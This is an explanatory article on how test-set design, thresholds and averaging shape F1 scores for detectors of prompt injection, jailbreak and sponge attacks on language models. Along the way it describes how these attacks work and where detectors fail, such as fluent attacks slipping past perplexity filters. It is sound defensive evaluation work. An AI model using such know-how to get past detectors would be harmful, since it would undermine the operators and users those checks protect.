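# F1 scores for detectors of prompt attacks on language models: how the test set shapes the result

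## How a prompt-attack detector is built and scored

Companies build chatbots, search tools and automated assistants on large language models (LLMs), which take text as input and produce text in response. A prompt attack is input text written to make the model, or the application built on it, act against the wishes of its operator or user. Many defences are detectors, programs that label each input as an attack or benign. Researchers test a detector on inputs whose true labels they know, and they often summarise the result in one number, the F1 score. That score depends on the test inputs as much as on the detector, so the same detector can score well in one study and badly in another.

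A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, consider prompt injection in applications that combine an instruction (screen this applicant) with data from elsewhere (the applicant's résumé). The attacker alters the data so that the application carries out a task the attacker chose. In a direct injection, the attacker types the injected text into the application. In an indirect injection, the text is in an email, a web page or a calendar entry that the application later reads for somebody else. A sponge attack makes a model produce excessively long output, which wastes computation and slows the service. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, warn that a single such query can monopolise hardware that other users share.

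Researchers disagree about the borders between these types. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats jailbreaks and injections as separate types within one family of attacks. A test set with "prompt injection" in its name therefore may or may not contain jailbreaks. Prompt injection kept first place in OWASP's 2026 ranking, and "unbounded consumption", the entry nearest to sponge attacks, rose four places (Help Net Security, *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10*, 2026).

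The simplest place for a detector is in front of the model, where it reads each user prompt and passes on only those it labels benign. Some detectors instead inspect the model's response. An agent is an LLM that carries out a task by calling tools, such as an email search or a banking function, and reading what they return. Indirect injections arrive in those returns, so the detector goes between the tool's output and the agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) studies a set-up that either drops a flagged output or stops the task and asks a human, so the user loses the whole task when the detector raises a false alarm.

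### Kinds of detector

Most detectors compute a number from the input and compare it with a cut-off. They differ in where the number comes from.

A perplexity filter uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). A jumble of characters has a higher perplexity than ordinary prose, and the filter flags any text above a cut-off. Liu and colleagues also test a windowed version, which splits the text into stretches and flags it if the perplexity of any stretch is too high. The method is fast and takes little compute, but it measures only how predictable the text is. It therefore works far better against non-semantic attacks, which use meaningless strings of tokens, than against semantic attacks, which use fluent language.

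To build a fine-tuned classifier, developers take a small pretrained language model and train it further on examples labelled attack or benign until it returns a probability that a new text is an attack. Liu compares fifteen of these classifiers, which range from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters and include PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Their input limits range from 512 to 2,048 tokens, so a long document has to be split into pieces. Which texts a classifier flags depends on its training examples, and only two of the fifteen came with enough published detail for Liu to audit those examples.

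A probe is a small classifier that detects attacks from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce while processing an input. Developers train it on activations recorded from known attacks and known benign inputs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares such a probe with a language model that acts as judge. At a false-alarm rate of 3.5% of benign inputs, the probe caught 68.2% of indirect injections and the judge caught 46.0%. Operators need access to a model's activations to use a probe, and providers usually do not give this access when the model runs behind their interface.

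Similarity search compares the input with known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the steps. The operator collects these attacks and stores each as an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The system then embeds every incoming prompt with the same encoder and flags it if its similarity to the stored attacks exceeds a threshold. This can catch a paraphrase of a stored attack. An attack unlike any in the store gets a low similarity score, however harmful it is, so detection depends on the stored attacks as much as on the method.

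The last kind of detector uses a language model as a judge. Liu gives the judge the user's request and a single tool output, and asks whether the output contains an attempt to steer the assistant into anything beyond the request. The score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the first token of the answer. A judge needs no training on attacks, but its results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* tried four wordings on 10,054 prompts, and the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also raised false alarms on 18.9% of the benign prompts, compared with 1.4% for the wording that caught 11%.

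Real systems often run several kinds of detector in sequence. SHIELD, the sponge-attack defence of Sivaroopan and colleagues, starts with a similarity search, then looks for known attack strings inside longer text, and calls a judge only for the remaining queries. This order saves time because the judge takes about 1,600 milliseconds per query, compared with 97 and 63 for the two earlier stages.

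### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x as an attack if s(x) is at least a threshold θ. Otherwise, it lets x pass. The scale of the score is arbitrary. PIGuard returns a probability, and its default threshold is 0.5. JailGuard, the detector of Zhang and colleagues, makes eight slightly altered copies of a text prompt, sends them to the model, and measures how far the answers diverge. It flags the prompt as an attack if any two answers diverge by 0.02 or more.

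Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but makes it miss more attacks. A detector's operating point is the threshold in use, together with the resulting rates of these two errors. Some researchers keep the default threshold, while others choose the one that gives the highest F1 on a validation set, a part of the data reserved for such decisions. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) uses the default of 0.5 for every model in its main table so that they are comparable, but notes that in deployment each would run at the threshold with the best F1 on validation data.

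A third way to set the threshold is to limit the false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues compute the perplexities of a set of clean texts and choose a threshold at which the filter flags no more than a given fraction of them, for example 1%. *PVDetector* (2026) applies the same rule to every detector in its comparison that needs a threshold, using 100 randomly drawn benign queries. With only 100 queries, a 1% limit allows just one to be flagged, and a single unusual query can shift the threshold considerably.

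Liu's results for PIGuard on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel and office work, show how much the choice of threshold matters. At the default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the benign tool outputs, which would stop 59.8% of the tasks, since one false alarm is enough to stop a task. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of benign outputs, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections.

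### The confusion matrix and the numbers that come from it

Once the threshold is set, every test input falls into one of four cells in a table called the confusion matrix. Suppose a test has 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, and the detector flags 80 of the attacks and 10 of the benign inputs.

| | Flagged as attack | Passed as benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
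| Benign | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) | 100 |

Recall is the fraction of attacks that the detector flags, here 80/100 = 0.80. Many papers call it the true-positive rate, and some report its complement, the false-negative rate, which is 0.20 here. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the fraction of benign inputs that the detector flags, here 10/100 = 0.10. Precision is the fraction of flagged inputs that are attacks. The detector flagged 90 inputs and 80 of them were attacks, so precision is 80/90 = 0.889.

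F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 0.842.

The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller of the two numbers than the ordinary average is, so a detector with very low recall has a low F1 score even if its precision is perfect. Accuracy, the fraction of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, is (80 + 90)/200 = 0.85.

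Suppose the operator lowers the threshold, and the detector now flags 95 attacks and 30 benign inputs. Recall rises to 0.95, precision falls to 95/125 = 0.76, and F1 is 0.844. F1 is nearly the same at both thresholds, but the lower one produces three times as many false alarms, which an operator with mostly honest users would notice immediately.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in many papers) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) objects to studies that report only AUROC, because a detector in use needs a threshold and a good ranking does not guarantee that anyone will choose the right one.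 For example, if every attack scores 0.30 and every benign input scores 0.20, the AUROC is 1, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 catches no attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates both the ranking and the allow-or-block decisions at low false-positive rates.

### Choices that come before the detector runs

Whoever assembles a test makes several decisions before any detector sees an input, and each can move the reported score:

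- which attacks to include;
- which benign inputs to set against them;
- in what proportion to mix the two;
- from which sources to take both;
- who tunes the detector, and on which part of the data.

The first step is to collect attacks. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had succeeded against the target model, reasoning that a failed attack is of little use to a developer. Two of the authors checked the jailbreaks by hand. A collection that includes failed attacks gives the detector a different problem. Liu uses fixed attacks from public benchmarks and calls the resulting detection rates upper bounds, because an adaptive attack, developed against the particular detector, would lower them.

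Benign inputs vary just as much. The text part of the JailGuard test has 6,000 general questions from instruction datasets, whereas Liu's agent tests use the records and confirmations that tools return. ProtectAI v2, a classifier in Liu's comparison, had an FPR of 1.2% on ordinary business emails and 30.1% on AgentDojo's benign tool outputs.

Precision and F1 both depend on the attack share, the fraction of test inputs that are attacks. Zhang and colleagues use two attacks for every three benign inputs, a share of 40%. The counts in Liu's paper give shares of 28% for the test built on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, 42% for AgentDojo, and 67% for BIPIA, a benchmark of indirect injections in emails, tables and code. NotInject, one of the six test sets in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), has 339 benign inputs and no attacks. Recall is undefined on such a set, so the FPR is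 the relevant measure.

The source of the data can affect a detector's score more than any other factor. At a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo and 95.1% of those in BIPIA. Liu found BIPIA material in PIGuard's training data.

Tuning is the choice most easily overlooked, because papers often describe it in a single sentence in an appendix. Zhang and colleagues chose JailGuard's threshold using a random 70% of their dataset and then reported results on the whole dataset, so most of the inputs behind the published accuracy of 86.14% on text had already helped to set the threshold. Liu sets the threshold for a 1% false positive rate on the same benign inputs used in the evaluation, and says that this favours the detectors. *PVDetector* uses 100 benign queries for calibration and only the remaining samples for evaluation.

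When the detector is a language model, the rule for handling unusable answers also belongs on the list. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, excludes failed, refused and malformed responses from its metrics, except where it explicitly counts a refusal as a flag. In deployment, the system still has to block the page or let it through when the detector gives such a response.

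## What F1 measures and what moves it

Three quantities determine F1: the attack share p, the recall r and the false-positive rate f.

Take a test with N inputs, of which pN are attacks and (1 − p)N are benign. The detector catches rpN attacks, misses the other (1 − r)pN, and raises f(1 − p)N false alarms. The harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Substituting the three expressions and cancelling N gives

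F1 = 2pr / (pr + p + (1 − p)f).

Recall depends only on how the detector classifies attacks, and the FPR only on how it classifies benign inputs. Adding more attacks or more benign inputs of the same kinds therefore changes the attack share but not recall or the FPR. The table shows results for one detector, with a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, on four tests of 100,000 inputs each.

| Attack share | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
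|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The detector makes both kinds of error at the same rates in all four rows. F1 falls because there are more and more false alarms for each attack. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by p makes this explicit:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + a), where a = f(1 − p)/p.

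The quantity a, the number of false alarms per attack in the test, is 0.05 in the first row and about 50 in the last. F1 depends only on a and recall. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) uses an equivalent formula, with the true-negative rate 1 − f in place of f.

In a test made almost entirely of attacks, a is close to zero and F1 approaches 2r/(1 + r). For this detector that limit is 0.97, even if it flagged half of all benign inputs. When attacks are very rare, F1 is roughly 2rp/f, so halving the attack share roughly halves the score.

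### The score of a detector that flags everything

A program that flags every input has a recall of 1 and an FPR of 1. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of inputs that are attacks. That is 0.67 on a balanced test and 0.95 when 90% of the inputs are attacks. A program that flags a random fraction q of its inputs has a recall and an FPR of q, and its F1 is 2pq/(p + q), which grows with q. Flagging everything therefore gives the highest F1 for a program that learns nothing from its input, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

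The published tests have different shares of attacks, as given earlier, so their baselines vary widely. A detector that flags every input has an F1 of 0.57 on JailGuard's text test. On Liu's agent tests, its F1 is 0.44 for τ-bench, 0.59 for AgentDojo and 0.80 for BIPIA.

Every reported F1 needs to be compared with the baseline of flagging every input, because the same score can be poor on one test set and very good on another. If 90% of the test inputs are attacks, an F1 of 0.90 is worse than the baseline. If only 1% are attacks, the baseline is 0.02, and a detector with a recall of 0.95 needs an FPR below 0.2% to reach 0.90. Readers can calculate the baseline only if the paper gives the number of attacks and benign inputs.

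*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), from Singapore's government technology agency, compares detectors on a private test set of 770 benign prompts and 159 attacks. The researchers picked the benign prompts by hand from the traffic of public-service chatbots and produced the attacks with an automated generator. A detector that flagged every prompt in this set would have an F1 of 0.29. Two of the detectors they compared scored lower than that, Meta's Prompt Guard at 0.23 and the prompt-attack filter in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails at 0.12.

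A detector that scores below the baseline can still be informative. The published precision and recall imply that Prompt Guard flagged 25 of the 159 attacks (16%) and 37 of the 770 benign prompts (5%). It missed most attacks at this threshold, but was three times as likely to flag an attack as a benign prompt. F1 alone would not reveal a possible error in the results for Amazon's filter. Its F1 is 0.12, and its published figures imply that it flagged 59 of the attacks and 767 of the benign prompts, an FPR of 99.6%. Swapping its verdicts would raise its F1 to 0.76. This looks more like a recording error than a weak detector, although the published figures are not enough to confirm that.

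### Attack sets of different size

Researchers often pair several attack sets with the same benign set and report an F1 for each attack set. These scores are not comparable unless the attack sets are the same size. Suppose a detector raises 50 false alarms on the shared benign set and catches 90% of the attacks in each of two sets. With 1,000 attacks, F1 is 1,800/(1,800 + 50 + 100) = 0.92. With 100 attacks, it is 180/(180 + 50 + 10) = 0.75.

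The detector catches the same fraction of both kinds of attack, but a reader of those two scores would probably conclude that it struggles with the second kind. The scores differ because the same 50 false alarms amount to 0.05 per attack in the first calculation and 0.5 in the second. With 50 false alarms, a detector that caught all 100 attacks in the smaller set would score only 0.80, lower than the 0.86 it would score on the larger set with a recall of 0.80.

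The remedy is to report recall for each attack set and the false positive rate (FPR) once, since all the attack sets share the same benign set. If a paper gives F1 and precision for each set, along with the counts, readers can calculate the recall.

### True negatives and the case for F1

The formula for F1 omits true negatives, the benign inputs that the detector correctly lets through. This omission was deliberate. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces the measure to C. J. van Rijsbergen's 1979 book on information retrieval, the study of search. A search engine correctly leaves out an enormous and often unknown number of irrelevant documents, and adding more of them to the collection should not improve its score.

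The same property is useful in tests of prompt-attack detectors because a tester cannot raise F1 by padding the benign set with easy inputs. In the earlier example of 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, the detector caught 80 attacks and raised 10 false alarms. If the tester adds 9,800 short greetings and the detector flags none of them, accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.997 and the FPR falls from 10% to 0.1%. F1 stays at 0.842 even though the attack share drops from 50% to 1%, because the detector still catches 80 attacks and raises 0.1 false alarms per attack.

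F1 also makes it easy to spot a detector that never flags anything, because its score is 0. Brabec and Machlica (2018) point out in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* that the same detector has an accuracy of 99.9% when one input in a thousand is positive. They cite a survey of 517 papers on imbalanced data, 201 of which still used accuracy.

F1 is a reasonable summary for comparing detectors on one fixed test set, because the attack share is the same for all of them and any difference in score comes from the detectors. A detector with higher recall and a lower FPR than another also has a higher F1, whatever the attack share. The comparison is harder when one detector catches more attacks and the other raises fewer false alarms.

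Critics of F1 disagree about how much of this case to accept. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) argues that the measure rests on a mistake and is unsuitable in most contexts. Christen and colleagues accept it where the negative class is of no interest, but doubt that this holds for most classification problems. In their example, with 300 positive and 700 negative cases, three classifiers all reach an F1 of 0.769 but raise 12, 100 and 148 false alarms. If the negatives were users of a chatbot, the first classifier would obstruct fewer than 2% of them and the last would obstruct 21%. Christen and colleagues advise always reporting precision and recall with F1, and this difference is a good reason to do so. A detector that screens honest users' requests should have its FPR reported too.

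### The price of a miss and of a false alarm

A missed attack may leak a customer's records, while a false alarm may make a user rephrase one question. In an agent system that stops the whole task at every flag, the false alarm may do more harm. An operator can decide how much weight to give each error, but F1 has weights built into its formula. On a large test set, when the score is F, one more miss lowers it (2 − F)/F times as much as one more false alarm does. A miss therefore counts as much as 3 false alarms when F1 is 0.5, and about 1.2 when F1 is 0.9.

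Christen and colleagues reach a related result by rewriting F1 as a weighted average of recall and precision. The weight on recall is precision/(precision + recall), so it differs from one detector to the next. They object that the importance of recall should depend on the problem rather than the detector, and compare F1 to an elastic ruler.

Le and colleagues tested judges instructed to work out the user's intent, criticise their own first verdict and then decide. GPT-5.1 has the highest F1 in their main comparison, 0.8711, and a precision of 0.9766, but its recall is only 0.7862, so it misses more attacks than two judges with lower F1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite has an F1 of 0.8440 and a recall of 0.8679, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview has an F1 of 0.8538 and the highest recall, 0.9182. The error counts in the table follow from the published precision and recall, and the last two columns apply the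 formula at other attack shares.

| Judge | Attacks missed (of 159) | False alarms (of 770) | F1 on this test (17% attacks) | F1 at 50% attacks | F1 at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 13 | 37 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 21 | 30 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

GPT-5.1 misses 13 more attacks than Flash-Lite and raises 27 fewer false alarms. On this mix of inputs, Flash-Lite is the better choice for any operator who considers a miss worse than about two false alarms. The team also uses Flash-Lite as its judge in production, mainly because it takes 1.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 seconds for GPT-5.1.

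GPT-5.1's first place also depends on the attack share, the proportion of inputs that are attacks. Gemini 3 Flash Preview would overtake it on F1 at an attack share of about 21%, and Flash-Lite would do so above 25%, so GPT-5.1 would come last of the three on a balanced test. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) describe this kind of reversal in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* and warn that researchers could pick the attack share at which their own method wins. They suggest plotting F1 against the attack share instead of reporting one value.

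Such a plot requires only recall and the FPR, so the test itself can have any attack share. Brabec and colleagues argued in 2020 that matching a low real attack share can leave too few attacks to measure recall well, and that it is better to measure both rates accurately and calculate the rest. This reversed the advice in Brabec and Machlica's 2018 paper, which said a test set should resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, ideally with no sampling. Errors in either rate still affect the calculated F1. GPT-5.1's FPR is based on three false alarms, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Its F1 at a 1% attack share could therefore be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.84, before allowing for error in its recall.

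### The threshold that maximises F1

The threshold that gives the highest F1 on validation data depends on the share of attacks in that data as well as on the detector.

Lipton and colleagues derive the threshold that maximizes F1 for a detector with calibrated scores, meaning that 30% of inputs with a score of 0.3, for example, are attacks. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of attacks plus the number of flagged inputs. Flagging one more input with score s adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if 2s is larger than the current F1. The detector should therefore flag an input if its score is at least half the highest F1 the detector can achieve on that data. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the best threshold is never above 0.5.

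To maximize F1, a detector that produces any kind of score should flag an input if its score is at least J(1 − p)/p times as common among attacks as among benign inputs. Here p is the share of attacks in the data, and J = TP/(TP + FP + FN) at the best threshold. With fewer attacks in the data, a score has to be more typical of attacks before flagging it improves F1.

A hypothetical detector that rates each input high, medium or low illustrates the effect. It rates 60% of attacks high, 35% medium and 5% low. For benign inputs, it rates 1% high, 9% medium and 90% low.

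| Attack share | F1, flag high only | F1, flag high and medium | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.972 | **0.974** |
| 50% | 0.75 | **0.93** | 0.67 |
| 10% | **0.71** | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 1% | **0.46** | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The threshold that maximises this detector's F1 depends on the share of attacks in the tuning data. On balanced data, that threshold flags inputs with medium or high scores and gives a false positive rate (FPR) of 10%. When 10% of the inputs are attacks, it flags only those with high scores, which lowers the FPR to 1% but also lowers recall from 0.95 to 0.60. When 95% are attacks, it flags every input, even though the detector is fairly good at telling attacks from benign inputs.

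Lipton and colleagues conclude from their rule that if a program picks its threshold to maximise expected F1 on each batch of inputs, its verdict on one input depends on the others. An input with a 10% chance of being an attack is flagged if it is the most suspicious in its batch. In a large batch where every other input has a 50% chance, the best achievable F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same input passes. This is a poor basis for a security decision, because whether a prompt is dangerous doesn't depend on the other prompts in the batch.

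The effect also appeared in an experiment on real data. A program was trained to assign 26,853 subject labels to medical articles, with thresholds chosen to maximise the average F1 across labels. For some rare labels the program had no useful evidence, and the best thresholds were so low that it assigned labels such as "Platypus" to more than a third of the test articles.

Choosing the threshold on a small sample adds a further error, which Lipton and colleagues call a winner's curse. The threshold that scores best on the sample does so partly by luck, so its F1 falls on new data. They analyse the extreme case in which the detector's scores carry no information. The search can then settle on a threshold that is far too strict if the sample has fewer than about (1 − p)/p² inputs, where p is the share of attacks. That limit is 90 inputs when 10% are attacks and 9,900 when 1% are. Testing on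 data that was not used for tuning does not correct a bad threshold, but it prevents luck in the tuning from inflating the reported score.

### Averaged and pooled scores

Researchers who test a detector on several sets, or on several parts of one set, can combine the results by averaging the F1 scores or by pooling the counts and calculating F1 once. When the sets are of equal size, the two methods give the same result for accuracy but can give very different results for F1.

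Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, give an example from cross-validation, where researchers split a dataset into equal parts, called folds, and test on each fold after training on the others. Their task had 1,504 documents, 1% of them positive, in four folds. The F1 scores of the folds were 100%, 89%, 38% and 50%, with a mean of 69%. Averaging precision and recall across the folds and then taking their harmonic mean gave 73%, while computing F1 from the pooled counts gave 58%. In a second example, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, so precision there was undefined. Counting that fold as zero gave a mean F1 of 67%, and leaving it out gave 89%. Software that silently skips such a fold therefore raises the mean F1, even though the classifier missed every positive in that fold.

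Pooling makes sense for cross-validation folds because they are random pieces of one dataset and every input counts once. Combining results from separate benchmarks is harder. Suppose a detector catches 950 of 1,000 attacks in benchmark A and 50 of 100 in benchmark B, and raises 50 false alarms on 1,000 benign inputs in each. Its F1 is 0.95 on A and 0.50 on B. The mean is 0.73 and the pooled F1 is 0.91. The pooled score hides the failure on B because B contributes so few attacks, while the mean gives both benchmarks equal weight even though A has ten times as many attacks. Reporting F1 separately for each benchmark avoids having to choose between the two.

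The mean has another weakness, because the baseline differs between sets. Lipton and colleagues consider two tasks with positive shares of 50% and 10%. Flagging everything scores 0.67 on the first and 0.18 on the second, a mean of 0.42. A perfect score on the first task alone would raise the mean to 0.59, and on the second alone to above 0.8. An average over benchmarks therefore leaves the most room for improvement on the sets with the smallest share of attacks. Powers goes further and calls averaging F1 meaningless. The reason, according to Christen and colleagues, is that an average of recalls is still a proportion of attacks, but F1 is not a proportion of anything, so neither is its mean.

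Le and colleagues test whether combining several judges improves detection, using averages over five folds. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to GPT-5.1 raised the mean F1 by 0.0020, and the best combination of three judges beat the best pair by 0.0050. If GPT-5.1 had caught one more attack in the main comparison, its F1 would have risen by 0.004. They describe the gains from combining judges as modest, and these two are no larger than the effect of one or two prompts.

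A paper may also average F1 over the attack and benign classes of a single test and still call the result F1. On a test with 1% attacks, the earlier detector with a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 has an F1 of 0.28 for the attack class. Its F1 is 0.97 when the benign class is treated as the positive class. Macro F1, the plain mean of the two, is 0.62. Weighted F1, which weights each class by its size, is 0.97. Micro F1 pools the counts of both classes and equals accuracy, 0.95.

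"Macro F1" has two definitions, according to Opitz (2024) in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Some authors average the F1 scores of the classes, and others take the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and recall. The results can differ by as much as 0.5. Opitz surveyed 42 papers describing language-processing competitions and found that only 23.8% gave a formula for their measure.

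### Other summary measures

The usual alternatives to F1 differ in how the attack share affects them. The table shows four measures for the same detector, which has a recall of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05.

| Measure | 50% attacks | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| F2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

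F-beta is a version of F1 with an adjustable emphasis on recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

F-beta equals F1 when β = 1, and a larger β gives recall more influence. With β = 2, GPT-5.1 drops to last among the three judges above, scoring 0.82 against 0.86 for Flash-Lite and 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. F-beta suits an operator who knows that misses are worse than false alarms, but it still depends on precision, so it changes with the attack share.

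Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the true-negative rate, (r + 1 − f)/2. It does not depend on the attack share, which Opitz shows is rare among common measures. A detector that flags everything always gets 0.5. For the same reason, balanced accuracy does not reveal when false alarms far outnumber real detections, a weakness that *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) points out. In the last column of the table, 98% of the flagged inputs are benign, but balanced accuracy is still 0.95.

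The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, where TN is the number of true negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for random guessing at any attack share, so it needs no separate baseline. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) summarises the studies that prefer it to F1 for these reasons. Although supporters often recommend MCC for imbalanced data, imbalance still affects it. In the table, it falls from 0.90 to 0.13 as attacks become rare. MCCs from a balanced test and a test with 1% attacks are therefore no more comparable than F1 scores from those tests.

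All these measures describe a detector at one threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every threshold. Researchers move the threshold from strict to lenient, plot precision against recall, and measure the area under the curve. A perfect ranking gives 1. Random scores give an area equal to the share of attacks in the test set, as *Precision-Recall Curve (PRC) Classification Trees* (2020) explains, so an AUPRC of 0.5 is no better than chance on a balanced test but very good on a test with 1% attacks. Brabec and colleagues show that changing the share can also reverse the order of two classifiers ranked by AUPRC.

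AUROC does not change with the attack share, and researchers disagree about whether to prefer it or AUPRC when attacks are rare. Brabec and Machlica object that AUROC gives weight to thresholds nobody would use, since 99.99% of the FPR range is irrelevant to an operator who can tolerate an FPR of at most 0.01%. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common claim that AUPRC is always better for imbalanced data, and argues that whether a measure should depend on the share of positives depends on the application. A team comparing how well detectors rank inputs across test sets with different attack shares has reason to use AUROC. AUPRC is more useful to a team that knows the attack share it will face and cares how many of its alerts are real.

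## Semantic and non-semantic attack sets

Recall is an average over the attacks in a test, and a detector may catch nearly every attack of one kind and almost none of another. For perplexity filters, recall depends most on whether the attack reads as language. Semantic attacks use fluent, meaningful text, while non-semantic attacks rely on a meaningless string of tokens that attackers usually find with an automated search.

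Many attacks have both semantic and non-semantic parts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, adds a meaningless string to a request in plain English. Researchers generally count the result as non-semantic because the attack depends on the string. A message in cipher looks meaningless until it is decoded, so it fits neither group well. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EOGen, a sponge attack that is even harder to classify. Its prompts are short sequences of English-like words that do not form a sentence. Sivaroopan and colleagues, who use EOGen to test SHIELD, call it a combination of semantic and non-semantic parts in their main text but non-semantic in an appendix.

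*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) uses a stricter definition of "semantic" for jailbreaks. The prompt must be fluent, with a perplexity in the range of ordinary text. It must also contain no short span whose removal would make it harmless, because the harmful content is the meaning of the whole prompt.

The condition about short spans would exclude many indirect injections. An attacker may add an instruction to an email in perfect English, but deleting that one sentence leaves the email harmless. The injection is semantic in the looser sense but doesn't meet the stricter definition, so two papers that both report recall on "semantic attacks" may have tested quite different kinds of attack.

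Checking for a short span is also much harder than checking fluency. A program can compute perplexity quickly, but showing that no short span carries the attack requires deleting spans and testing what is left. Pratap and colleagues did part of this by removing 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt from the end. A safety filter gave the same verdict on all the shortened versions of each prompt, but this test does not cover spans at the beginning or in the middle. Their classification of older attacks is also questionable, because they list PAIR, which uses one language model to write prompts that jailbreak another, among the attacks with unusual token statistics, although text from a language model is normally fluent.

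### Perplexity filters

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model assigns each token in the text a probability of 1/30, the perplexity is 30, as though the model were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens at each step.

An automated search picks tokens for their effect on the target model, so a language model would rarely predict them from the tokens before them. Suppose a prompt has 20 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/30 each and 20 meaningless ones with a probability of 1/20,000 each. The whole prompt's perplexity is √(30 × 20,000), or about 775. A windowed filter that computes the perplexity of the meaningless half separately gets 20,000. A prompt in fluent English stays near 30 whether it asks for a recipe or for something dangerous, because perplexity depends only on how predictable each token is from the ones before it.

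Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the plain and windowed filters against GCG attacks on five chat models with six or seven billion parameters. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a set of unmodified harmful requests, so the filters passed all of those requests and reacted only to the strings that GCG added. The plain filter let through at most 1% of the attacks on any model. The windowed filter, with windows of ten tokens, let through none.

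On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, the windowed filter wrongly flagged an average of 8.9% of prompts, ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on which of the five models computed the perplexity. A detector that catches every attack at an FPR of 8.9% has an F1 of 0.96 on a balanced test. Jain and colleagues nevertheless consider it untenable to drop one legitimate query in ten, and suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need a further check.

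In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) examined which benign prompts cause false alarms. They used GPT-2, a small open model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of 1,407 GCG attacks, 79 jailbreaks written by people and about 175,000 benign prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG attacks scored above 1,000, but some benign prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the problem was worst with program code, mathematics, misspellings, odd symbols and languages other than English. The same perplexity filter can therefore have a low FPR on a benign set of English essays and a high FPR on a benign set of short programming questions.

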